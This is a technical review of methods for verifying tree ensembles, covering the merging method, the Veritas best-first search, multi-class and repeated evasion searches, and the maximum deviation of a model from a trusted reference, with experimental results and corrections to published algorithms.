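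Chen and colleagues used this method to map how far each pixel in images of handwritten digits can change by itself before the prediction might change. Many pixels could take any value without affecting the prediction. In an ordinarily trained model, a very small change to some pixels might be enough to alter it, but such pixels were much less common in a model trained to be robust. The usual importance score for tree ensembles, the average gain in training from splits on a feature, assigned some importance to more pixels. It gives one ranking for the whole model and provides no guarantee about any particular input.

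*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses the same box structure to measure how widely a property fails. Its method, BoxQTE, gives upper and lower bounds on such measures for fairness and robustness, and can be stopped at any time.

### The 2019 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method with boosted trees on nine public datasets. They scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and averaged the certified L∞ radius over 500 inputs per dataset. For comparison, they computed the exact radius with the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, and a lower bound with its linear relaxation. Both were so slow on forest cover, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and MNIST that they used only 50 inputs for each of those datasets. Times are per input and include the whole binary search.

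| Dataset | Trees, depth | T, L | True radius | Share certified | Time, merging | Time, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, 6 | 2, 1 | 0.210 | 99% | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 3, 2 | 0.049 | 86% | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60, 8 | 2, 2 | 0.030 | 87% | 0.10 s | 4.6 s |
| Forest cover | 80, 8 | 2, 3 | 0.028 | 79% | 3.4 s | 355 s |
| Web spam | 100, 8 | 2, 1 | 0.00076 | 66% | 0.40 s | 47 s |
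| MNIST digits | 200, 8 | 2, 2 | 0.011 | 100% | 5.1 s | 367 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200, 8 | 2, 1 | 0.014 | 86% | 11.8 s | 1,150 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300, 8 | 4, 1 | 0.0028 | 79% | 1.29 s | 68 min |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000, 4 | 4, 1 | 0.057 | 81% | 0.59 s | 23 s |

The advantage was greatest on HIGGS, where merging was more than 3,000 times faster than the exact solver. The linear relaxation took 50 minutes there and certified only an eighth of the true radius, and it certified less than a third on all nine datasets. The comparison used the relaxation of the minimum-distance program, which at (3, 7) was much looser than the relaxation of the program that maximises the score at a fixed distance. It left out the tighter relaxation, so it doesn't show how merging compares with the best linear programming bound.

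An attack that uses only the predicted class gave upper bounds on the radius. On web spam the average bound was 0.027, about 35 times the true value, so the attack alone would have made the model look far more robust than it was.

Dynamic programming along the groups tightened most of the bounds a little, but the added running time varied widely. On HIGGS it raised the certified radius from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and increased the time from 1.29 to 22 seconds. On ijcnn1, one level with dynamic programming gave a slightly tighter bound than two levels without it, in about half the time.

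The method also worked on models trained to resist small input changes. For the robust MNIST model, it certified 96% of the true radius. It proved that 78% of test images keep their correct classification when every pixel changes by up to 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for MILP.

Some of these percentages are uncertain. On the four slowest datasets, the exact average covers 50 inputs and the certified average covers 500, so the choice of inputs may explain part of the difference. The two MNIST averages are both rounded to 0.011, so they may not match exactly.

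Devos and colleagues later reran both methods on new models with the same tree counts and depths, and averaged both over the same inputs. Merging certified 84% of the true radius on MNIST, 57% on forest cover and 46% on HIGGS. On the other four datasets it certified between 69% and 92%, similar to or higher than the earlier results. A newer solver made MILP faster on most datasets. On MNIST, MILP took 30 seconds per input, so merging was 7 times as fast, down from 71. On HIGGS, MILP still took 44 minutes, about 900 times as long as merging.

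### Why the merging stalls

One of three weaknesses that Devos and colleagues identify is that each level takes far more computation than the one before. If every tree has eight reachable leaves and none of them conflict, repeatedly merging in pairs gives groups of 64 nodes, then 4,096, then almost 17 million. Conflicts remove many of these nodes but do not stop the growth, and the verifier must store every node of one level to build the next.

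On ten inputs from the forest-cover data, two levels with T = 2 took 0.43 seconds on average and three levels took 11 seconds. With a fourth level, the method reached the 8 GB memory limit after eight and a half minutes without producing a result. No setting takes between 0.43 and 11 seconds, so a verifier with five seconds per input can use only the two-level bound. The method is anytime in principle, but in practice it has only two or three stopping points.

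Another weakness is that much of the merging doesn't tighten the bound. A merge helps only if the best nodes of the groups it joins conflict, and the algorithm doesn't check for this first. In the worked ensemble, merging Trees 2 and 3 takes six comparisons and removes one impossible pair, but the bound stays at 7 because the two trees' best leaves overlap. Merging Trees 1 and 3 lowers it to 6, and merging Trees 1 and 2 lowers it to 3. The search in the next section avoids much of this wasted work by extending only the most promising combination, and it usually certifies a larger radius.

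The method also produces no witness until the last merge, so if the upper bound is too high to prove a property, it is unclear whether a bad input exists or the bound is just loose. For their comparison, Devos and colleagues had to construct a lower bound by adding the lowest total in each group. Every input scores at least that much, so the bound is valid but very weak. After merging Trees 1 and 2, the lower bound is −4 − 3 = −7, while the upper bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2.

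A verifier can do better with little computation by picking an input from the box of the best merged node and scoring it with the full model. In the example, that box contains every input with x1 below 4. Picking (2, 2) gives 2, the true maximum, but (2, 7) gives −2, and the verifier cannot tell from the merged graph which input is better.

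## Best-first search with bounds at any time

Unlike merging, best-first search extends only the partial combination that currently looks most promising. Devos and colleagues used this idea in a tool called Veritas, which gives an upper bound immediately, tightens it in small steps and finds actual inputs along the way. They presented it in a 2020 preprint and then, with different main experiments, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021.

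### The queue and its priorities

A state in this search is a partial leaf combination, with one leaf from each of the first few trees and at least one input that reaches them all. The search keeps its states in a queue, which starts with a single state that contains no leaves. At each step it removes the state with the highest priority and, for each compatible leaf of the next tree, adds a new state that extends the removed one with that leaf. A leaf is compatible if its box overlaps the common box of the leaves already chosen.

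The priority of a state s is

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the total of the leaves chosen so far. The estimate h(s) takes the highest compatible leaf value in each unopened tree and adds them up. This is a form of A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

Here is the whole search for the highest score of the worked ensemble:

| Step | Leaves chosen | Score so far | Estimate for unopened trees | Priority |
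|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 3 + 2 + 2 | 7 |
| Open Tree 1 | +3 | 3 | −2 + 1 | 2 |
| | −2 | −2 | 2 + 2 | 2 |
| Open Tree 2 after +3 | +3, −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open Tree 3 | +3, −2, +1 | 2 | none | 2 |
| | +3, −2, −3 | −2 | none | −2 |

The first bound is the sum of the best leaves, 7. Opening Tree 1 lowers it to 2, because x1 < 4 rules out the +2 leaves of both other trees, and x1 ≥ 4 lowers Tree 1's own best value by 5. If the requirement is that no score exceeds 4, the proof is already complete. Two steps later the search reaches a complete combination that scores 2. Nothing left in the queue has a higher priority, so 2 is the maximum and the search ends without extending Tree 1's −2 leaf.

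The same search settles the neighbourhood within a distance of 1.5 of (3, 7), where one level of merging failed. The starting bound is 3, and opening Tree 1 lowers it to −2, which proves that the model rejects every input in the neighbourhood.

### Why the bound is valid

If an input x reaches all the leaves of a state s, then in each unopened tree it reaches a leaf that is compatible with s, because x lies in both the leaf's box and the box of s. The value of that leaf is at most the highest compatible value in its tree, which is the value h(s) includes. Summing over all the trees, the score of x is at most f(s). Search theorists call an estimate admissible if, like this one, it may be too optimistic but is never too pessimistic.

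The states in the queue together cover every input in the region. The starting state covers all of them, and opening a tree only divides a state's box among the new states. The input with the highest score M therefore always lies in the box of some state in the queue. That state's priority is at least M, so the highest priority in the queue is always an upper bound on M. When the state at the front of the queue is complete, its priority is also the score of a real input, so it equals M.

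The bound never rises during the search. Opening a tree replaces its best compatible leaf with a particular leaf whose value is no higher, and the smaller box can only rule out leaves in the remaining trees.

The estimate can still be very loose, because it compares each unopened tree with the state but not with the other unopened trees. The order in which the trees are opened therefore affects the bound. In the worked ensemble, opening Tree 2 first gives a bound of 3, and opening Tree 3 first gives 6.

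The twenty pairs of cancelling trees from the earlier sections are a particularly bad case. Each unopened pair adds 2 to a state's priority, although its true contribution is 0. Before the bound can reach 0, the search must extend every state that leaves at least one pair unopened, and about 275 billion states leave exactly one. Merging avoids this if the two trees of each pair are neighbours. In the worst case, both methods take a number of steps that grows like L^M, where L is the average number of leaves per tree and M here is the number of trees.

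### Finding inputs early

A plain best-first search may run for a long time before it completes any combination, because states with few leaves tend to have the most optimistic priorities. To find inputs sooner, Veritas also runs a relaxed search with the priority

g(s) + w · h(s)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A smaller weight discounts the optimistic part, so the search favours states that have already collected a high score. Each complete combination yields an input and therefore a lower bound. Veritas then raises w and continues with the same queue, so it doesn't have to start again.

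If the relaxed search finds a score S, the true maximum is at most S/w. To see why, let s be the state in the queue whose box contains the best input. The search chose a complete combination with score S ahead of s, so g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ S. The maximum is at most g(s) + h(s), so if g(s) is not negative, w times the maximum is at most w·g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ S.

The guarantee can fail if g(s) is negative. Suppose two stumps share a test and give 0 and 1 if it is true, and −10 and 13 if it is false. With w = ½, the priorities after opening the first stump are 0.5 for the true branch and −3.5 for the false branch, so the search returns a score of 1. The guarantee would then imply a maximum of at most 2, but the actual maximum is 3.

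The remedy is to add a constant to every leaf of a tree so that none is negative, and to subtract it from the total at the end. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) adjust leaf values this way in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*. For the worked ensemble, the constants add up to 7, so the maximum of 2 becomes 9. With w = 0.9, the relaxed search finds an input that reaches this maximum and proves that the shifted maximum is at most 10, so the real one is at most 3. With w = ½, it finds the same input but proves only that the real maximum is at most 11, which is a looser bound than the sum of the trees' best leaves. Veritas therefore uses the relaxed search mainly to find inputs and takes its upper bounds from the plain search.

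The 2024 paper describes a newer relaxation that avoids this problem. Among the states whose ordinary priority is within a fixed tolerance of the highest, the search uses a second rule to choose which to open, for example the one with the most leaves chosen. The first complete combination it selects scores within that tolerance of the maximum, whatever the signs of the leaf values, and both bounds come from a single queue.

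### Constraints on the inputs

For limits on single features, Veritas deletes the excluded leaves before it starts, as merging does. For other constraints, it checks each new state and drops it if no input in its box satisfies them. For example, under the rule x1 + x2 ≤ 10, a state with the +2 leaves of both Tree 2 and Tree 3 has x1 ≥ 6 and x2 ≥ 5, so Veritas drops it and never explores its extensions. The upper bound remains valid if the check keeps some states that violate the constraints, but dropping a state that contains a valid input could make the proofs wrong.

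Devos and colleagues used such constraints to examine what a model had learned. One model, with 100 trees of depth 10, predicted the order of magnitude of a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Starting from "epic" and "challenge", Veritas searched for a few extra words that would raise the prediction most. Adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted view count by almost five orders of magnitude, though adding these words to a real video may not have the same effect.

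Veritas was also used to search a model that estimates the probability that a football shot becomes a goal. The search for the 200 best shots from outside the penalty area returned a plausible cluster in front of the goal, but also a cluster next to the corner flags. The training data contained only 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, and eight of them were goals. The annotators had probably recorded most kicks from there as passes or crosses, and labelled one a shot only when it went in or forced a save. A held-out test set would not have exposed this, since the same annotators would have labelled it.

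Later implementations of Veritas accept only limits on single features. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, worked around this by turning other constraints into extra trees. They wanted to prove that a tree ensemble which chooses actions, such as a robot's next move, never leads to an unsafe state. This requires many queries about whether the ensemble chooses a given action in any state that meets certain conditions. If a condition is that y − x = 3 for whole numbers x and y, they add one tree for each pair of values that breaks it. At that pair, the tree subtracts a penalty as large as the whole range of the ensemble's scores, so the action cannot win there. It adds nothing elsewhere. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but these conditions usually involve few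 variables.

The proofs ran at least ten times faster with Veritas than with the Z3 logic solver or Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. The tree ensembles performed about as well on these tasks as the neural networks they were trained to imitate, and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

### Searching for two inputs at once

Veritas can also maximise g(b) − f(a), the difference between two models' outputs introduced in the first section. Each state now has two partial leaf combinations, one for a and one for b, and the search extends them alternately. To compute a state's priority, Veritas adds the highest compatible leaf value in each unopened tree to b's sum and the lowest to a's sum, then subtracts a's sum from b's. This priority is at least as large as any difference reachable from that state, so the proof above still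 applies.

In the worked ensemble, suppose only x1 may differ between a and b. The search then drops any state whose two boxes share no value of x2. The starting priority is 7 − (−7) = 14. Opening Tree 1 for b lowers it to 2 − (−7) = 9, and opening Tree 1 for a lowers it to 2 − (−3) = 5. The pair b = (2, 2) and a = (5, 2) achieves 5, so the bound is exact after two steps.

### Radii on seven datasets

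The ICML version reran merging and MILP, as reported in the last section, and also tested Veritas on the same models. Each method estimated the robustness radius of 100 to 900 inputs per dataset. Times are averages per input.

| Dataset | Share of true radius, merging | Share of true radius, Veritas | Time, merging | Time, Veritas | Time, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 57% | 99% | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 37 s |
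| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 91% | 0.25 s | 6.5 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 46% | 88% | 2.9 s | 1.5 s | 44 min |
| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.8 s | 0.3 s | 9.3 s |
| MNIST | 84% | 86% | 4.3 s | 2.2 s | 30 s |
| Web spam | 69% | 95% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 36 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 92% | 95% | 0.07 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s |

Veritas certified more of the radius than merging on every dataset, but the improvement on MNIST was only two percentage points. Veritas was the slowest method on the 1,000-tree model that distinguishes 2s from 6s. The MILP solver did unexpectedly well on that model, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why.

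Veritas also had far more predictable running times, with a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds on forest cover, against 32 seconds for merging. It never needed more than 150 MB of memory, while merging often failed with 4 GB. Merging was faster at the start on three datasets because its first level removes many conflicting pairs without spending time on estimates. This suggests running one level of merging before the search, but the experiments did not test this.

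The MILP solver ran for 114 hours over all seven datasets. Its bounds stayed loose until just before it found the optimum, so stopping each run once they were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes in total. Veritas ran for 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the true radius.

### Stress tests in the preprint

The 2020 preprint has no MILP comparison, but it includes three comparisons with merging that the main text of the ICML version leaves out. In one, Devos and colleagues trained a digit classifier on MNIST with 50 trees of depth 5. They picked a digit and a target class and ran the usual ten-step binary search for the smallest change that would let the target overtake the predicted class. They repeated this 1,260 times, for a total of 12,600 bound computations. Veritas had the tighter bound in every one, but this changed the certified distance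 in only 15.5% of the searches, because a tighter bound helps only if it turns a failed proof into a successful one.

Veritas proved that its distance was optimal in 99% of the searches. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the search knows the exact distance once it has found a flipped image at one distance and ruled out any at a slightly smaller distance, with only one whole number between the two. Veritas reached merging's best bound faster than merging did in 98% of the 12,600 computations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

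The task in the stress test was to find the highest score over all inputs instead of within a neighbourhood, using four datasets, ensembles of up to 400 trees and a two-minute limit. Veritas consistently produced much tighter bounds than merging. On two of the largest models, trained on insurance claims from Allstate, it found no complete combination in time and so had no lower bound.

The third test generated 2,160 random problems per dataset by limiting the range of some features. Between 10% and nearly all of the leaves remained reachable, and each problem had 30 seconds. The text gives the sizes as 25 to 500 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, but the preprint's own breakdown accounts for all 2,160 problems with ensembles of 25 to 200 trees. These are the shares that Veritas solved exactly:

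| Dataset | 25 trees | 200 trees | Depth 3 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 100% | 87% | 100% | 90% |
| Forest cover | 100% | 46% | 93% | 51% |
| HIGGS | 75% | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Allstate | 86% | 10% | 68% | 5% |

Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging. For the other problems, the preprint reports the gap as a percentage of the upper bound. Veritas's gap was at most 50% in more than 95% of all cases for California housing, forest cover and Allstate, and in 69% for HIGGS. Merging achieved this in 3% to 11% of cases. A gap of 50% is still wide. For example, an upper bound of 10 and an input that scores 5 would rule out a score of 15 but leave open whether a score of 8 is possible.

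The easiest dataset, California housing, has 10 features, and Allstate has 130. The number of features probably explains part of the difference in difficulty but not all of it, because HIGGS was harder than forest cover despite having fewer features.

### More than two classes

Chen and colleagues compare the predicted class with one other class at a time. This is enough for a robustness radius, because the prediction changes only if some other class scores higher. It isn't enough for determining whether an attacker can obtain one particular class, because that class must score higher than all the others at the same input.

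Devos, Cascioli and Davis give an example with three trees and three classes. Each leaf holds a count for each class, and the class with the highest total wins:

- Tree 1 gives (5, 2, 4) if age is below 40, otherwise (5, 18, 12).
- Tree 2 gives (2, 3, 13) if height is below 200. Otherwise it gives (3, 17, 3) if age is below 50 and (5, 0, 0) if not.
- Tree 3 gives (8, 1, 1) if body mass index (BMI) is below 28. Otherwise it gives (1, 2, 13) if height is below 200 and (1, 17, 2) if not.

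At age 32, height 175 and BMI 20, the totals for classes A, B and C are 15, 6 and 18, so A beats B. At height 201 the totals are 16, 20 and 8, so A beats C. Class A can beat each of the other classes on some input, but no input makes it beat both.

The multi-class version of Veritas maximises the lead of the target class over its strongest rival. For each state, it sums the highest compatible counts for the target and the lowest compatible counts for each rival separately, then subtracts the largest rival total from the target's total. No input in the state's box can give the target a bigger lead than this difference, so the bound is valid.

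At the start of the example, class A can total at most 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. The lowest possible totals are 3 for class B and 5 for class C, so the bound is 18 − 5 = 13. Opening Tree 1 gives a priority of 8 for ages below 40 and −1 for the rest. Opening Tree 2 for ages below 40 gives priorities of −3 and −4. The highest remaining priority is −1, which proves, without opening Tree 3, that class A always trails by at least one.

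Devos and colleagues tested about 136,000 targeted questions on seven datasets. On six of them, the pairwise method failed to settle between 7% and 30% of the questions for boosted trees and between 9% and 27% for random forests. They call these results incorrect, but "inconclusive" is more accurate. When the method finds a rival that the target cannot beat anywhere in the region, it validly proves that the target can never win there.

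The models had 5 to 20 boosted trees per class or 10 to 40 trees per forest, small enough that no search timed out. On the boosted models, the joint search was much slower than the pairwise searches, taking 0.84 seconds per question on MNIST compared with less than 0.01 seconds. The joint search has to consider the trees of every class together, whereas a pairwise search needs only those of two classes. In a random forest, all the classes share the same trees, and the joint search was sometimes faster.

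### Thousands of searches on one model

Verifiers often repeat the same search for thousands of inputs. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 searches for flipped inputs on each of ten datasets. On boosted trees, the 10,000 searches for a dataset took between 6 seconds and 12 minutes with Veritas, and between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours with MILP. The comparison slightly favours Veritas, because MILP had to find the nearest flipped input and Veritas only had to find one within a fixed distance.

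Random forests were much harder. Veritas took between one minute and three hours, and MILP reached a six-hour limit on six datasets. On MNIST, the time for Veritas rose sharply when the forest grew from 75 to 100 trees. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found boosted ensembles easier to verify than forests, often by a factor of up to ten. This is probably because forests usually have deeper trees that all carry equal weight, so a partial combination gives less information about the final score.

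Flipped inputs for the same model tend to change the same features. On MNIST and web spam, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the flipped inputs. Cascioli and colleagues therefore fix the rarely changed features at their original values, which removes many branches, and search the smaller ensemble. Any flipped input found this way is valid for the full model. If the search finds none, a sound verifier has to repeat it on the full ensemble, because an attacker could still change the fixed features. On average, the restricted search missed 6.4% of the flipped inputs that the full search found. With the full search as a fallback, Veritas ran up to 4.5 times faster, but the speedup comes from inputs that are not robust, since robust inputs still require the full search.

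Nobody appears to have published a GPU version of Veritas, although the method allows one. The bound is valid whichever state the search opens next, so many processors could each open a different state near the front of the queue. They would waste some work on states that a single processor would never have reached. Enumeration is easier to parallelise because each box is a separate task, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani present their tool VoTE as suited to large-scale parallel computing. In neural-network verification, *FocusBranch* (2026) describes processing many cases at once on a GPU as routine.

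## The largest deviation from a trusted reference model

The searches described so far need a limit, such as a score that no input may exceed. Often nobody knows what the limit should be, because a high score is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Wei and colleagues deal with this by comparing the model with another model that people already regard as safe. They look for the input where the two differ most:

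maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

The model under assessment is f, and the reference model is f₀. The certification set C contains the inputs that the claim must cover, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. In the experiments, D is the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The experiments use probabilities because two yes-or-no decisions can only be the same or different.

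Suppose the reference for the worked ensemble gives 1 if x1 is at least 6 and 0 otherwise, and D is the absolute difference between the two scores:

| Inputs | Ensemble | Reference | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 < 4, x2 < 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 < 4, x2 ≥ 5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 ≤ x1 < 6, x2 < 5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 ≤ x1 < 6, x2 ≥ 5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 ≥ 6, x2 < 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ 6, x2 ≥ 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

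The maximum deviation is 3, which occurs where x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is below 5. Its location is as useful as its size, because an investigator can use it to find the rejected interval that no single tree contains.

### Reference models and certification sets

A reference can be a model that a profession has used for decades, such as the FICO credit score in lending or CHADS₂, a points score for stroke risk, in medicine. It can also be a readable model that experts have checked. Engineers in semiconductor factories, for example, like decision trees because they can explain them to their managers, and they accept a tree only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it uses make sense.

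Some reference models are trusted only because of their track record or a regulator's approval, and may themselves be opaque. The maker of an updated medical device can avoid a new approval by showing the US Food and Drug Administration that it is substantially equivalent to the approved device, and a small maximum deviation would be evidence of that. An online shop could compare a retrained recommendation model with the one it already runs.

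The certification set C should contain every input the model might receive, however improbable. For a medical model, that includes a body temperature of 27°C. For a model trained only on men, it could include women. C can be the whole input space when there are few features. With many features, most of that space looks nothing like real data, so Wei and colleagues define C as every input within a distance r of some data point. They measure distance in L∞, so each neighbourhood is a box. The radius doesn't have to be small, and the data don't need labels. At r = 0, the calculation reduces to ordinary testing on the data points.

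The maximum deviation can change with the choice of data and radius. If the data for the worked ensemble are (2, 2) and (8, 8), it is 2 for any radius below 2. At r = 2, the box around (2, 2) reaches x1 = 4, and the maximum deviation rises to 3.

### Why readable models are easy to compare

If f and f₀ are both decision trees, each pair of overlapping leaves gives one deviation, and the largest of these is the largest deviation between the trees. Finding it takes at most L × L₀ comparisons for a tree with L leaves and a reference with L₀ leaves. For example, Tree 3 of the worked ensemble, compared by itself with the reference above, gives six leaf pairs. Five of them overlap, with deviations of 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the largest deviation is 3. The sixth pair would give 4, but that would require x1 to be both below 4 and at least 6.

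Additive models are easy for a different reason. Their score is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, sometimes converted to a probability at the end. Within one leaf of the reference tree, f₀ is constant, so the deviation is largest where the sum is highest or lowest. If the certification set is a box, each function can be maximised or minimised separately. The problem then splits into searches over one feature at a time, and the time grows in proportion to the number of features.

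For example, suppose we keep Trees 1 and 2 and replace Tree 3 with a stump that gives +1 if x2 is below 5 and −1 otherwise. Where x1 is below 6, the x1 part ranges from −4 to 1 and the x2 part from −1 to 1, so the total ranges from −5 to 2. The reference is 0 there, so the largest deviation is 5. Where x1 is at least 6, the total ranges from −1 to 1 and the reference is 1, so the largest deviation is 2 and the overall maximum is 5.

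An additive model can also serve as the reference. The verifier subtracts the two models feature by feature, then maximises and minimises the difference. For models that output probabilities, this works only if D measures the difference in log-odds rather than in probabilities. For linear models, the certification set can be any convex set, not just a box.

### Adding the reference to an ensemble

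For a tree ensemble, Wei and colleagues add the leaves of the reference tree to the graph of overlapping leaves. If the ensemble has K trees, a clique with one leaf from each of the K + 1 trees defines a region where both models are constant, so the deviation between them is constant too. They search these cliques using an estimate from best-first search that uses the worst compatible leaf from each tree not yet searched.

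When D is an absolute difference and the ensemble's output is a plain sum or average, f − f₀ is itself a tree ensemble, with the reference as one more tree whose sign is reversed. The maximum deviation is the larger of the maximum of f − f₀ and the maximum of f₀ − f, so every method from the earlier sections applies, including mixed-integer programming and merging. For the worked ensemble, the two maxima are 2 and 3.

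The argument for additive models still applies when a boosted model turns its total into a probability, although subtraction no longer works. The verifier finds the highest and lowest totals within each leaf of the reference and converts them to probabilities. A reference with eight leaves needs 16 searches.

Treating the two directions separately also avoids an error in the estimate of Wei and colleagues, which picks, in each unopened tree, the compatible leaf that increases the deviation most and then combines the picks. With an absolute difference, the picks can have opposite signs and cancel. In the worked ensemble, suppose the search has chosen only the reference leaf for x1 < 6, whose value is 0. Tree 1's pick is +3, Tree 2 has only −2 available, and Tree 3's pick is −3. The total is −2, so the estimate is 2, although a deviation of 3 exists in that region. The highest leaves sum to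 3 and the lowest to −7, so a valid estimate is 7.

When the certification set is made of boxes around data points, the verifier can delete every leaf that touches none of the boxes. The remaining leaves in a clique might still each touch a different box, so Wei and colleagues also check that they all meet the same one.

### When the running upper bound is valid

Algorithm 1 in the paper is a depth-first search. It starts with the tree that has the fewest leaves, usually the reference, fixes that tree's first leaf, and explores the combinations that include this leaf before trying the next one. The search keeps a lower bound, the largest deviation of any complete clique so far, and an upper bound, the largest estimate computed so far. Both start at 0. Wei and colleagues state that the two numbers bound the maximum deviation whenever the search stops.

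The printed procedure does not guarantee a valid upper bound if the search stops early, even if the estimates are valid. In the worked ensemble, suppose the search begins with the reference leaf for x1 ≥ 6. The ensemble gives 1 or 2 there and the reference gives 1, so the estimate is 1. If the search stops here, it reports an upper bound of 1, but the true maximum is 3, in a region it has not looked at yet. In general, the upper bound becomes valid for the whole certification set only when the search has computed an estimate for every leaf of the first tree. It is valid sooner if the search takes those leaves in descending order of their estimates, because the first estimate is then the highest. Wei and colleagues suggest this order as a way to find large deviations early, but the algorithm doesn't require it.

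The printed upper bound also cannot tighten, because it only ever moves up. A valid estimate never increases as the search adds leaves to a clique, so the bound stays fixed once the search has seen every leaf of the first tree. In the worked ensemble, it reaches 7 at the reference leaf for x1 < 6. Opening Trees 2 and 1 lowers the estimates in that region to 2 for x1 below 4 and 3 for x1 from 4 to 6. These estimates prove that no deviation exceeds 3, but the algorithm still reports 7. This doesn't matter if the search runs to the end, because its lower bound is then the exact answer. If the search stops early, the upper bound it reports is no tighter than it was after the first tree.

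The same flaw slows the search, which abandons a branch only if the overall upper bound is no higher than the best deviation found, regardless of the branch's own estimate. After finding the deviation of 3, the search would still explore the branch for x1 below 4, where the estimate is only 2.

Both problems are easily solved if the search computes the estimates for all the leaves of a tree before fixing any of them, and keeps the estimates for the cliques it has yet to explore. The upper bound is then the larger of the highest remaining estimate and the best deviation found. It falls as the search finishes the branches with the highest estimates, much as the bound from the queue in Veritas does. Wei and colleagues had not released their code when they published, so it isn't clear whether their experiments used the algorithm as printed.

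### Mortgages, incomes and a dip in a curve

The reference models in the case studies are readable decision trees with eight leaves each. One dataset is a sample of US mortgage applications from 2018, of which lenders approved nearly 93%. Its reference tree splits first on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials) of 70.9%. Wei and colleagues imagine that experts trust this tree and want to replace it with an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that learns one curve per feature. Such models reached a balanced accuracy of at most 72.3% on this data.

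The search for the largest positive difference, where the additive model is more favourable than the tree, always led to applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 52%. The tree gives them a low probability of approval, but the additive model gives them a much higher one, largely because they had requested a preapproval. An expert might decide that the tree is right to turn such applicants down.

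The largest negative difference occurs in a group of applicants to whom the tree gives the same 65% chance of approval. The worst case is an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 52%, an income of at most $28,500 and a loan for at least the full value of a $120,000 home. The additive model gives this applicant a much lower chance. An expert might agree with the additive model here, since the tree gives very different applicants the same chance.

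The clearest discovery came from the Adult Income data, a standard dataset for predicting whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest deviations were among married, well-educated people with high capital gains, whom the reference tree rates 99.6% likely to have a high income. When the certification set had a radius of 0.6 or less (in standard deviations, for numerical features), the worst input had a capital loss of less than $80. At a radius of 0.8 or more, the capital loss was between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model's curve has an odd dip. People who report capital losses usually do so to offset gains and tend to have high incomes, so the dip, which the smaller certification sets missed, is probably an artefact.

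For linear and additive models, expanding the certification set from the test data to neighbourhoods around it increased the deviation, and it jumped at a radius of 1, where categories such as marital status can first change. For single trees, the deviation did not change with the radius because the test data already contained the worst pair of leaves.

More complex models were not always further from the reference. On the Adult Income data, the accuracy of the readable models at first rose with little increase in deviation, then stalled while the deviation kept growing. Models past that point add risk without being more accurate. On 2.26 million Lending Club loans, additive models deviated much less than linear ones. The additive model's curves flatten out, while a straight line keeps rising or falling up to the most extreme input. Both kinds are readable, which made their deviation easy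 to compute but not necessarily small.

### Random forests under a two-hour limit

Wei and colleagues also ran the search on random forests, for up to two hours per model, and then used the best bounds available. On the Adult Income data, the upper bound fell as they added trees. They conclude that adding trees does not increase the deviation, probably because averaging makes the model smoother. On the Lending Club data, the upper bound stayed at about 0.7 regardless of the number of trees. That is a weak guarantee, since it would allow the forest to predict a 95% chance of repayment where the reference predicts 25%.

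Lower bounds became harder to find as the forests grew, because the search has to fix one leaf in every tree before it finds a real deviation. Large forests therefore had a wide gap between the two bounds. Wei and colleagues counted how often the search reached a complete clique and concluded that the estimates were discarding many branches, especially in forests. But a search that runs out of time also completes few cliques, so the count may overstate how well the discarding works.

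A falling upper bound proves that the maximum deviation falls only if the upper bound for a larger forest is below the lower bound for a smaller one. But adding trees to a forest cannot raise its expected maximum deviation. A forest of 101 trees is the average of the 101 forests made by leaving out one tree. At any input, the deviation of an average is at most the average of the deviations, so the larger forest's maximum deviation is at most the average maximum deviation of the smaller ones. The smaller forests all have the same expected maximum deviation because the trees are random and interchangeable. This argument does not cover boosted trees, because each boosted tree corrects the earlier ones and the model adds them up.

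### Does this favour readable models?

Arguments for readable models have usually been about explanations. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued for using only readable models in high-stakes decisions, partly because an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards may not match what the model does. An unusual input can then look harmless in the explanation and still cause serious harm. Wei and colleagues add a reason that does not depend on explanations. They can compute the largest deviation exactly and quickly for trees and additive models, but for a forest they got only bounds after two hours.

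They also consider an assessor who can only query the models. Suppose both models are readable, in the sense that a few regions cover the certification set and each model's output changes at most in proportion to distance within each region. If the two models' regions overlap in π pieces and there are d features, the shortfall between the largest deviation found in q queries and the true maximum is at most of order

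(π/q)^(1/(d+2))

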